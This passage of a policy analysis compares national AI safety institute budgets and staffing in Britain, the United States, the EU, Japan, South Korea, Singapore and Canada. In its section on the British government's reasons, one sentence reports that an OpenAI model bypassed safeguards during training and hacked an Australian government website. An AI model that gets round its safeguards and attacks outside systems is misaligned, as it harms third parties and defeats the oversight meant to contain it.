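The biosecurity lab will use AI to detect biological threats. Detection may well reduce the harm from a dangerous AI model, but it is different from testing the model. Most of the cyber money is likewise for using AI to defend British systems.

The National Agentic Security Unit is the hardest to classify. Its £40m is for monitoring rogue AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) and responding to incidents, which is close to what UK AISI does. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were already looking at how to respond to such incidents. Koopman and Professional Security both list the unit separately from the institute's £120m, so the core budget here excludes it. If the government later moved the unit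 into UK AISI, the institute's budget would rise without Britain spending more.

### The government's reasons

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the taskforce, wanted influence. In a speech at London Tech Week in June 2023, he said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and claimed that its £100m was more than any other government was dedicating to AI safety. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models. Five months later, the institute's founding document added the aim of keeping both Britain and humanity from being surprised by AI.

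The Labour government that took office in 2024 gave more prominence to national security and economic growth. When it renamed the institute in February 2025, it said UK AISI would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also said this would spur economic growth, reasoning that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it.

By October 2026 the government's stated reasons were mostly about national defence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he wanted Britain to be among "the hardest countries in the world to attack" with AI. He confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with AI developers and the US government. The government had run two pilots that used AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, and said the pilots had helped identify and fix more than 1,000 of them.

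When it announced the £120m, the Treasury said the money was meant to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding what AI can do, to build "a shared scientific understanding" by testing new systems, and to develop technical standards. It also argued that the wider security package would give investors the confidence to build in Britain. Koopman reported that Healey told MPs AI was the clearest case of a "necessary role for the state".

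Of these aims, a shared scientific understanding and technical standards could benefit every country, while early access, investor confidence and influence mainly benefit Britain. Influence is still a motive, at least among the institute's supporters. techUK, which had asked the government to increase the institute's funding, called the institute "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence".

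The change of language is weak evidence of a change in purpose, because the speakers had different audiences. A Chancellor presenting a Budget is speaking to British taxpayers, and would stress the benefits to Britain even if most of the work helped foreigners. Sunak had the opposite incentive in 2023, when he was trying to persuade other governments to come to a summit. The institute has tested powerful new models throughout.

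The 2026 increase probably had more to do with events than with a change of philosophy. AFP linked it to growing concern about security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. LBC reported that 32 British government services went offline for a time. The Treasury announced the £120m only two days later, so it had almost certainly decided on the money before the PHP flaws became public, which makes the earlier incidents a more likely cause.

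### Objections to the spending and the remit

Under its new name, UK AISI would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and this narrower remit drew criticism as soon as the government announced it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, objected that it left out harms AI already causes, such as discrimination in automated decisions. The government replied that UK AISI should focus on the most serious risks.

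Both positions have some merit. Few organisations outside the AI companies can test whether an unreleased model would help somebody build a biological weapon, while universities and regulators can study bias in systems already in use. But this justifies narrowing UK AISI's remit only if others have the money and access to study bias, and the change did not give them either.

Other critics want AI development to slow down. LBC reported such calls alongside experts' warnings that, without controls, AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. A bigger testing budget doesn't address this objection, because a developer can still release a model after UK AISI has found something alarming. Narayan responded by telling companies not to release systems they couldn't adequately control and promising laws "wherever necessary". On 12 October the government said it would look at how companies might report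 serious AI incidents and near misses, and would explore strengthening a cyber security bill already before Parliament, but none of these steps would let UK AISI block a release.

A third complaint is that Britain should spend more on building its own AI. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) quotes a warning from UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, that the country risked "becoming a vassal state" through its reliance on foreign technology. The government accepted part of this. It gave £140m to its Sovereign AI programme by techUK's count, slightly more than the new money for UK AISI, and Narayan said that Britain must not rely entirely on technology built overseas. The new biosecurity lab seems at odds with that aim, because it will rely on up to £200m of credits from two American companies.

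Most of the businesses that commented on the Budget supported the £120m, although several of them sell security products and could expect to benefit from the wider package. Their complaints were about what the government had left out:

- Tarek Nseir of the consultancy Valliance welcomed the focus on safety but said that businesses needed clearer guidance.
- James Mackay of MetaCompliance, which sells security training, pointed out that most of the security money was for national defences, while many cyber-attacks begin with human error.
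- techUK noted that the government's plan for developing independent AI assurance (checks by outside firms on whether AI systems are safe and reliable) still had no dedicated funding.

The last complaint matters most for UK AISI. Private assurance firms could take over some of the routine testing, so the institute could concentrate on work that needs unreleased models or secret information. The government has promised more details of its support for the related field of AI verification, which involves checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Until it funds this, the institute will have to do more of the testing itself.

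## How much does the United States spend, and what should be counted?

CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 was $10m, $11m or about $15m, depending on who was counting. Some accounts also quote $55m, which covers all the AI work at its parent agency, NIST. The core budget is $10m, because that is what Congress set aside for CAISI itself. (Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, so it overlaps with Britain's 2025/26 for only six months.)

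### Four figures for one year

On 23 January 2026, President Trump signed the law that funds NIST, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, from the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. In a statement explaining the law, Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The $10m is a maximum, so NIST could have given CAISI less. It is also part of the $55m, so adding the two would count CAISI twice.

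NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the $11m as CAISI's existing base. NIST also puts its total AI funding for 2026 at $56.0m, $1m above the minimum that Congress set. The extra $1m at CAISI may be the same money, or may reflect rounding and inflation. The difference has little effect on the comparison with Britain.

Transformer's $15m figure includes $5m from the Technology Modernization Fund, half of a $10m loan. The fund pays for upgrades to government computer systems. NIST's accounts show $4.3m for IT modernisation from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, in fiscal 2025 and nothing from that agency in 2026. If the $4.3m was part of this loan, CAISI may have received less than $5m of new loan money in 2026. Either way, the core budget excludes loans.

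The table compares each figure with UK AISI's budget of £66m, or about $88m at an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Figure for fiscal 2026 | What it includes | UK AISI's budget is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | The most that Congress directed to CAISI | 8.8 |
| $11m | NIST's own base figure for CAISI | 8.0 |
| $15m | The $10m plus half of a two-year loan | 5.9 |
| $55m | All of NIST's AI work, including CAISI | 1.6 |

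CAISI's actual spending is harder to establish. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST $51.0m for AI, but NIST committed $38.2m (75%) of it. It had 81 AI posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. NIST expected to make up the shortfall by committing $70.0m in 2026, more than that year's appropriation. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so CAISI's own spending could have been above or below $10m in either year.

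### Proposals for more money

The Trump administration wanted to cut NIST's funding by more than half in fiscal 2027, from $1.85bn to $854m, although about two-thirds of the proposed cut came from ending one-off projects that Congress had added. AI was the only NIST programme the administration wanted to expand. It requested $27m for CAISI, up from a base of $11m.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, gives CAISI's total as $28.0m, but $27m is probably the better figure. The slides appear to credit CAISI with the full $17.0m planned increase in NIST's AI budget, from $56.0m to $73.0m, although $0.9m of that was for rising costs across NIST's existing AI work.

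Of the extra $16m, $11m was for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5m was for research and for publishing evaluations. NIST planned to create 34 posts, but pay and benefits would take only about a third of the money. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, equipment and communications.

A separate bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20m a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

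Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the $20m "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100m, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop.

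Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that a House rule also limited the sum. They said the rule stops bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that it blocked larger sums before anyone could formally propose them. CAISI's ceiling was $20m, exactly the amount in the bill. This account doesn't quite match the public record of an amendment offered and withdrawn, but it would explain why a committee whose leaders from both parties wanted more money approved $20m.

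The $100m figure also appears in the draft Great American AI Act, a much broader bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Transformer reported that the draft had lost most of its Democratic support because of a provision overriding state AI laws. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported that in late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI bill, with $100m a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress met on 3 January.

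His partnership with Trahan may not last that long. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting another of their joint bills, the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without him.

The next table shows what each proposal would do to the gap if Congress provided the full amount and Britain stayed at £66m.

| Proposal | Amount per year | What it is | UK AISI's budget divided by CAISI's |
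|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20m | Authorisation | 4.4 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27m | Request for an appropriation | 3.3 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100m | Authorisation | 0.9 |

Only the $100m figure would put CAISI's budget ahead of UK AISI's, and perhaps not for long. If Britain spreads its extra £120m over four years, UK AISI's budget will be about $120m a year. Obernolte's figure is also a rough guess at what CAISI needs, as he more or less admitted when he withdrew the amendment.

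Support for a bigger CAISI budget is broad. In April, 26 organisations, including universities, AI safety groups and technology companies, signed a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asking House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, and the administration requested an increase. Opposition to CAISI's work therefore doesn't easily explain the flat budget. Procedure and disputes over other parts of AI law seem to have done more to hold it back.

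### Where fiscal 2027 stands

None of the proposed increases had reached CAISI by early December 2026. Congress had passed no regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law signed on 2 September kept military construction programmes running until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The Energy Department was operating under the same arrangement. If CAISI was still funded at $10m a year, it received about $2m for the ten weeks from 1 October to 11 December.

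The House Appropriations Committee finished its bill, *H. R. 8845* (2026), in May. By Gates and Szakal's figures, the bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4m, slightly less than the president requested and $118.5m less than they got in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate bill by the committee's Republicans, lists $1.1bn for NIST as a whole and no separate figure for CAISI.

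These totals don't show how much either chamber would give CAISI. The House's $20m ceiling suggests at most that its appropriators were open to doubling CAISI's budget. CAISI would also compete for money within an agency with a shrinking budget. Even excluding one-off projects, both bills would give NIST less than the $1.18bn it received in 2026, though the Senate's figure is rounded and could represent a small increase.

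The committee had not yet debated the Senate's draft text. Its chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would meet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). If the two chambers can't agree, Congress may extend the stopgap, which would probably keep CAISI at about $10m a year.

Any AI bill that fails to pass before 3 January will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. This may not hurt CAISI, because Lofgren supports a larger budget. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, though Lau and colleagues don't report that it has made any commitment on funding.

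### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. He then formally established a Super Intelligence Force. Neither step seems to have brought CAISI any money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, still puts CAISI's allocation at $10m a year. In a statement described there, the White House mentioned the new force and a report on AI risks but announced no funding.

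This is to be expected, because a president can't create an appropriation by signing an agreement with companies. He could try to move existing money, but Congress restricted transfers between programmes in the 2026 law. If the companies hire more safety staff or outside auditors because of the accord, that will be private spending.

The force may still affect CAISI's budget indirectly. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Both could happen, since a president who relies more on CAISI has more reason to fund it and to care what it publishes.

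### CAISI's staff and standing

CAISI has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, by Transformer's count. The administration requested 34 new posts for CAISI, most of them technical jobs with salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. With benefits, the average new post would cost around $200,000 a year, so $10m would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts.

CAISI's salaries are low for the field. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the House science committee that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested that CAISI recruit them for "tours of duty", which would suit researchers willing to take a temporary pay cut. CAISI has still attracted some very good people, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. H.R. 9363 would also limit hiring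 by capping the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could employ. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have removed the cap.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director. A larger budget wouldn't fix this turnover, which may deter the kind of expert CAISI most needs.

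CAISI also had limited influence over decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them, and its findings apparently had little effect. Transformer described the export-control decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI was similarly peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No company or federal agency is legally required to act on CAISI's results.

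CAISI reportedly stopped publishing its assessments in June, which seems inconsistent with the administration's own budget request. NIST planned to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in fiscal 2027 if CAISI got the requested increase, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without the increase, it planned to publish four. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. If the halt continues, CAISI will miss even the lower target, although it can still test models and brief officials in private.

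### Safety work elsewhere in the government

The $10m leaves out any safety work by other federal agencies. This is a serious gap in the comparison, because the United States would match UK AISI by spending only about $78m a year outside CAISI. That is a tiny amount for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and it could easily go unnoticed in a larger programme.

But counting everything labelled "AI" would be worse, because most federal AI money pays for building or using AI. That isn't safety spending, and neither is Britain's spending on supercomputers. Money should count only if it pays for testing advanced models or studying their risks, and any category added for the United States should be added for Britain too.

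| Federal spending outside CAISI | Amount | Main purpose | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI work at NIST | About $45m in fiscal 2026 | Measurement, guidelines and standards | Partly |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | $30m in fiscal 2026 | Computing and data for researchers | No |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5bn committed by about 15 agencies | Using AI to speed up science | No |
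| Military AI infrastructure | $46bn requested for fiscal 2027 | Government-owned computing | No |

The strongest candidate for inclusion is NIST's other AI work, which includes guidelines and benchmarks for the performance, reliability and security of AI systems. Some of UK AISI's budget pays for similar work. If half of the $45m counted, the American total would be about $33m and Britain would be spending 2.7 times as much. Counting all of it would reduce the ratio to 1.6, but some of NIST's measurement research has little to do with the risks of advanced models. A strict comparison would then also have to include British spending on AI standards outside UK AISI.

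The National Science Foundation's research resource resembles Britain's publicly funded supercomputers in that researchers may use it to study AI safety or for unrelated work. The foundation had $8.75bn in total for 2026, and some of its university grants probably support safety research. The published totals don't list these grants separately, so any estimate would require going through the foundation's grants one by one.

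The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is much larger, but its money is for scientific discovery. Around 15 agencies have committed more than $5bn to it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, though that isn't an annual budget. Companies have promised another $2.5bn, in forms such as computing and access to their models. For fiscal 2027, both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2bn request for the department's AI and quantum office, while Senate appropriators proposed up to $467.8m for work related to the mission. Some of the project's computers could run safety tests, as could almost any large computer.

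A definition of safety spending loose enough to include defence spending on AI could badly distort the comparison. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46bn for government-owned AI infrastructure in the administration's 2027 request, or 4,600 times CAISI's appropriation. If 0.2% of that went to testing models for dangerous abilities, the United States would be spending more on such tests than Britain gives UK AISI. There is no published evidence that this much would go to testing, and the $46bn was only a request.

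Intelligence work is the hardest to count. The agencies whose experts can join CAISI's classified tests presumably pay their own staff, but they don't publish what they spend on this work. Britain has a smaller version of the same problem, since its National Cyber Security Centre works with UK AISI but has its own budget. Excluding this work for both countries is consistent, but it probably understates the American effort more, because American intelligence agencies have far more money.

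A reorganisation could change which spending counts, even if the government's activities stayed the same. H.R. 9363 would require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War Department. At the Energy Department, CAISI might get access to supercomputers and security experts that another budget already pays for, and could then do much more testing on the same $10m.

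## How much do the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada spend?

In late 2025 Japan's government decided it was spending far too little on AI safety. Its institute had about 30 staff and had received ¥380m from a recent budget. The government gave it another ¥8.8bn and set out to make it as large as UK AISI.

The commonly cited figures for the EU, Singapore and Canada date from 2022 to 2024 and need adjusting before they can be compared with UK AISI's £66m a year or CAISI's $10m.

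### The European Union

The EU's safety body is one unit of the AI Office, part of the European Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology (DG Connect). The often-quoted €46.5m was the start-up budget of the whole office. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission reallocated this money from existing budgets, and the scale of later funding was unknown in 2024.

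The €46.5m had no stated period, so it can't be converted to a yearly figure. It also paid for much more than testing, since the office enforces the EU's AI Act, draws up codes and standards, and encourages Europeans to use AI. The safety unit's own budget could therefore be much smaller. For illustration, a tenth of the money would be less than €5m, and a third would be about €15m. Even the full €46.5m, spent in one year, would be less than UK AISI's £66m, since a euro is worth less than a pound.

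The safety unit started slowly. By the Centre's count, the office still had no head for the unit and no chief scientist after more than 100 days of operation. Britain's new body had published a progress report within 81 days, by which time its recruits had more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. The Centre thought the delay was partly because the Commission had planned the office around the AI Act and gave it the duties of a safety institute only later, when governments announced the international network.

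Even exact figures would be hard to compare with UK AISI's, because the AI Office is a regulator. It can require developers to hand over documents on how they trained and tested their models. It can also investigate suspected breaches of the AI Act and punish them with fines. If it has serious grounds to fear a systemic risk, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* explains. (The Schwartz Reisman Institute is a research centre at the University of Toronto.)

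These powers affect how much a regulator can do with its budget. It can make developers do much of the testing at their own expense and report the results, so it may learn a lot with few testers of its own. But it also needs lawyers and investigators, and its technical findings have to hold up if challenged in court. A research institute can publish a tentative result and correct it later, but a regulator that withdrew a model because of one would be in serious trouble.

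The Centre for Future Generations worried that the double role would make it harder for the office to win companies' trust. It suggested that the office might do better to focus on enforcing the law and leave safety research to a new body, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Trust matters more for things that developers volunteer, such as early access to an unreleased model or a version with the safeguards removed, than for documents, which companies must supply anyway.

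The office's strictest rules cover models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). CSIS noted in 2024 that American companies developed almost all of these models. European taxpayers therefore pay mostly to supervise foreign companies. If a company makes a model safer to satisfy the office, users outside the EU may benefit too.

France also has its own body, INESIA, which AISI Japan lists as equivalent to an AI safety institute and as founded in February 2025. INESIA followed a testing programme by two French public bodies, the metrology laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria. The EU figure here covers only the AI Office. A total for Europe would also have to include national bodies like INESIA, without counting France again as a separate member of the international network.

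### Japan's small institute

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which the industry ministry and the Digital Agency supervise. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), a set of slides from July, describes three roles for the institute: helping the government with research and standards, connecting Japanese companies and laboratories working on AI safety, and representing Japan among the other institutes. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, as do five public research and technology bodies, including IPA. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

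Most of its published work is guidance for companies, including guides to evaluating AI systems, managing data, responding to incidents and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It brings healthcare and robotics specialists into its working groups on those industries because it expects society to accept AI more readily if these specialists have helped judge its safety.

Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) acknowledged in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the country's AI safety institute, that the institute could neither build its own evaluation tools nor carry out its own evaluations. It relied on partner laboratories and had recently begun to use contractors. The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, and the technology company NEC and others built a tool that checks whether a model produces harmful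 information. Both were released under the AI safety institute's name. The institute was not checking models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions.

The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money. It was arguing for an expansion, so it had a reason to make the situation sound bad. But the details are specific, and governments don't often write so negatively about a body they set up two years earlier.

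In the same plan, the Cabinet Office put the institute's staff at 31. This includes people who also held posts at IPA or RIKEN, a large public research institute, so the full-time equivalent was lower. The only budget figure given alongside was ¥380m from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025. A supplementary budget adds money partway through the year, usually for particular purposes, so the ¥380m may leave out salaries that IPA paid from its ordinary budget.

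The Cabinet Office concluded that Japan was far behind Britain and the United States. It compared Japan's ¥380m with Britain's initial £100m, which exaggerated the difference because the British money covered more than one year. The comparison with the United States was fairer. The Cabinet Office converted CAISI's $10m to about ¥1.5bn, roughly four times Japan's figure.

### Japan's ¥8.8bn expansion

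On 19 December 2025, a committee of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party called for the institute to grow from about 30 people to 60 as a first step. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200, which she said was the size of Britain's institute. Japan's AI Basic Plan followed four days later. According to AISI Japan, the plan used UK AISI's size as the benchmark and called for roughly doubling the Japanese institute's staff immediately.

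Japan's government used British spending as an argument for raising its own, whereas in the Olson–Zeckhauser model a country cuts its contribution to a public good when it sees another country paying for it. Japan may have wanted things that British testers don't supply. Its Cabinet Office planned evaluations of Japanese-language output and safety research on robots that work alongside people, and it wanted Japan to lead in writing international rules. Because these benefits are partly private, Japan's behavior doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that Japan doesn't regard British testing as a substitute for its own.

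Japan's government put ¥8.8bn into its supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 to strengthen its AI safety institute. That is 23 times the ¥380m in the previous year's supplementary budget and well above the $10m that the US Congress directed to CAISI.

Japan's Cabinet Office said in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）* that it would transfer the money for the institute to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) on 30 January 2026, and that METI would pass it on to IPA. IPA then pays private contractors to do much of the work, according to METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

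METI's schedule runs for 15 months, from January 2026 to March 2027. If the institute spends the whole ¥8.8bn on that schedule, it will spend an average of about ¥7bn a year. It would spend most of the money in fiscal 2026, although the money came from the fiscal 2025 budget.

METI's plan has two parts. In the first, contractors will study AI agents and the security problems they raise, write guidance for particular industries and develop tools for checking agents' safety. In the second, they will build datasets and a program for evaluating models for risks such as leaked information, disinformation and jailbreaks, and study how Japan could certify AI systems as safe.

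METI's targets are modest: one guide and one testing tool from the first part, and three datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme from the second. METI doesn't give the cost of either part, and the plan may not cover the full ¥8.8bn, so readers can't tell from these targets whether the money is well spent.

The government wants the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) to study the safety of robots that work with people, and some of the ¥8.8bn will pay for that research. METI's companion plan for this field, *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026), also gives the AI safety institute a larger role. The AIST money belongs in the safety institute's core budget if the institute commissions the work, as with UK AISI's research grants, but not if the ministry pays AIST directly, because it then belongs to another agency. The split between these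 two kinds of funding is unclear, so ¥8.8bn is best treated as an upper limit.

Most of the ¥8.8bn can't be going on salaries, because it comes to about ¥147m for each of the 60 staff. The Cabinet Office's spending plans include computing power and a dedicated environment for testing models, which UK AISI already has, as well as a study of how to evaluate leading models before release.

### Will Japan's increase last?

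A supplementary budget is a poor way to pay for permanent staff, because the government has to find new funding when the money runs out. Japan's regular budgets show little sign that it has solved this problem.

In *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, Japan's Cabinet Office listed ¥600m of fiscal 2025 funding for AI safety across government, with the institute at the centre of the work. For fiscal 2026, it appears to have requested ¥680m for a new programme in which the institute and its partners would help people use AI agents securely.

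The regular budget doesn't seem to include the request. In *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the Cabinet Office put spending on AI governance for fiscal 2026 at ¥1.1bn. Research into the transparency and reliability of generative AI accounts for about ¥800m of this, and studies under Japan's new AI law for about ¥100m. That leaves only about ¥200m for everything else, and the institute doesn't appear in any of the listed items.

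The most likely explanation is that the government moved the institute's money into the supplementary budget. METI says it is bringing the expansion forward, and its plan for the supplementary money includes similar work on AI agents. The institute may also receive regular funding that the ¥1.1bn doesn't include, since the Cabinet Office leaves out programmes whose AI spending it can't separate from their other spending. IPA's general grant could be one of them.

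Larger sums in the same budgets are easy to mistake for safety spending. Japan's regular AI budget for fiscal 2026 was ¥502.7bn, more than two and a half times the year before, but ¥387.3bn of it goes to one METI programme to develop AI models for robots. AI governance gets about 0.2% of the total. The Cabinet Office has also listed ¥24bn under AI governance in a separate package, which includes money to strengthen the institute, tackle online disinformation and help South-East Asian countries write AI rules.

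The Liberal Democratic committee recognised that relying on one-off money was a weakness, so it asked for stable yearly grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI. It also asked for the Cabinet Office to become one of the institute's supervising ministries, which requires a new law. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still described both changes as matters to be worked out that spring.

Staffing plans also fall short of the prime minister's target of 200 people. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute would reach 60 people in about a year and 100 by fiscal 2028. Britain may be further ahead by then, since the Cabinet Office reports that UK AISI already had more than 200 people in September 2025, about 90 of them specialists, and was aiming for 300.

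To reach 60 staff quickly, the Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend the institute a provisional total of 13 people for one or two years. Five would work on guidance for fields such as healthcare and finance, data quality and certification; three on security; three on administration; one on relations with foreign institutes; and one on surveying how people use AI. Even with all 13, the institute would need about 16 more people to reach 60. The government also wanted it to be able to pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants earn, and METI was adjusting IPA's pay rules to allow this.

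Japan's core budget will understate what its institute costs if home ministries keep paying the staff they lend to it, or if partner laboratories pay the researchers who do some of its technical work. The counting rule excludes other agencies' budgets for every country, but it probably leaves out more in Japan, where the institute has relied heavily on its partners.

During consultations in March 2026, participants told the Cabinet Office that the institute should set priorities that fit its resources and schedule. This seems sensible, because even 100 people would struggle to do everything on the roadmap well. The roadmap includes benchmarks, certification, sector guidance, incident reports, help for developing countries, and tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. UK AISI has a larger staff and has narrowed its remit.

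The frontier tests will probably depend on the companies' cooperation, as they do in Britain. The institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 to share information on evaluations and work together on tools. The Cabinet Office plans to build a testing environment and then use it on new products from companies that have signed such agreements.

On 14 July 2026, Japan's Cabinet approved a revised AI plan that called for substantially expanding the AI safety institute's capabilities, with help from foreign agencies and AI developers. The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* linked the early revision to the pace of innovation, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The article mentions no new funding for the institute.

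For now, Japan needs two figures, ¥380m for the small institute that existed until 2025 and ¥8.8bn for a burst of spending that will mostly end by March 2027. Treating the ¥8.8bn as a normal yearly budget would assume that the government will renew it, but leaving it out would ignore the biggest decision Japan has made about the institute since founding it.

### South Korea

South Korea announced its institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and opened it that November, the same month the Canadian AI Safety Institute opened. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory, hosts the South Korean institute.

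Japan's Cabinet Office groups South Korea with Singapore and Canada as countries that rely on open-source tools and their research communities to turn safety work into practical guidance. It says Britain and the United States have instead built testing capacity inside government. If this is right, a Korean core budget would leave out much of the relevant work, because universities and companies would be doing it with other money. But the description comes from a single slide, and the Cabinet Office used the grouping mainly to argue that Japan should combine the best features of each model.

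The right figure for South Korea would be the amount the government assigns to the safety institute through ETRI. ETRI's whole budget would overstate spending on the institute, just as NIST's $55m for AI overstates what CAISI gets. A grant for the institute alone could understate that spending if ETRI supplies researchers, offices or computing from its general funds. The table at the end of this section has no amount for South Korea, but this doesn't mean that South Korea spends little.

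### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore made an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the institute tests AI systems, studies how to design and deploy models safely, and works on ways to show where AI-generated content came from. According to AISI Japan, the Singapore institute also provides tools for testing language models, with the aim of developing international standards.

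Singapore seems to have saved time by building on an existing centre. By autumn 2024 it had red-teamed a leading model, while the EU's AI Office was still looking for someone to run its safety unit.

The Digital Trust Centre received a S$50m grant in 2022. The Centre for Future Generations describes it only as a set-up grant and doesn't say how long it was meant to last. People often put the institute's budget at S$10m a year, which matches the grant spread over five years. Spread over four years, it would come to S$12.5m a year, and over ten years to S$5m.

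Even if the grant does cover five years, it began about two years before the centre became a safety institute. If the centre spent the money evenly, it would have used about S$20m by May 2024, leaving S$30m to last until 2027. The Centre for Future Generations could not determine how much of the grant remained.

The S$10m also covers the whole Digital Trust Centre, some of whose research may have little to do with advanced AI. But it may leave out money Singapore has added since 2024, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency behind the centre, could also be paying for related testing from its own budget. S$10m a year is a reasonable guess at the centre's budget, but it isn't a confirmed figure for the safety institute.

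### Canada

Canada's April 2024 budget promised C$2.4bn for AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that C$50m of this, about 2%, was for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Centre for Future Generations says the C$50m covers 2024 to 2029, an average of C$10m a year. This average is more certain than Singapore's.

The institute is unlikely to have spent exactly C$10m each year. It opened about seven months after the budget, so it probably spent less in its first year. If it spent nothing before November 2024 and uses up the C$50m by the end of the fiscal year in March 2029, it will average about C$11m a year. But with inflation at 2% a year, C$10m in the fifth year would buy what C$9.2m bought in the first.

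The Centre called the Canadian money modest but stable. Stable funding can help a new institute recruit, since researchers are more likely to take jobs that are funded for several years. The US CAISI depends on a new appropriation every year. But the C$50m is still a pledge, because Canada's Parliament votes on departments' operating and grant money each year, and a later government could give the institute more or less than the 2024 budget promised.

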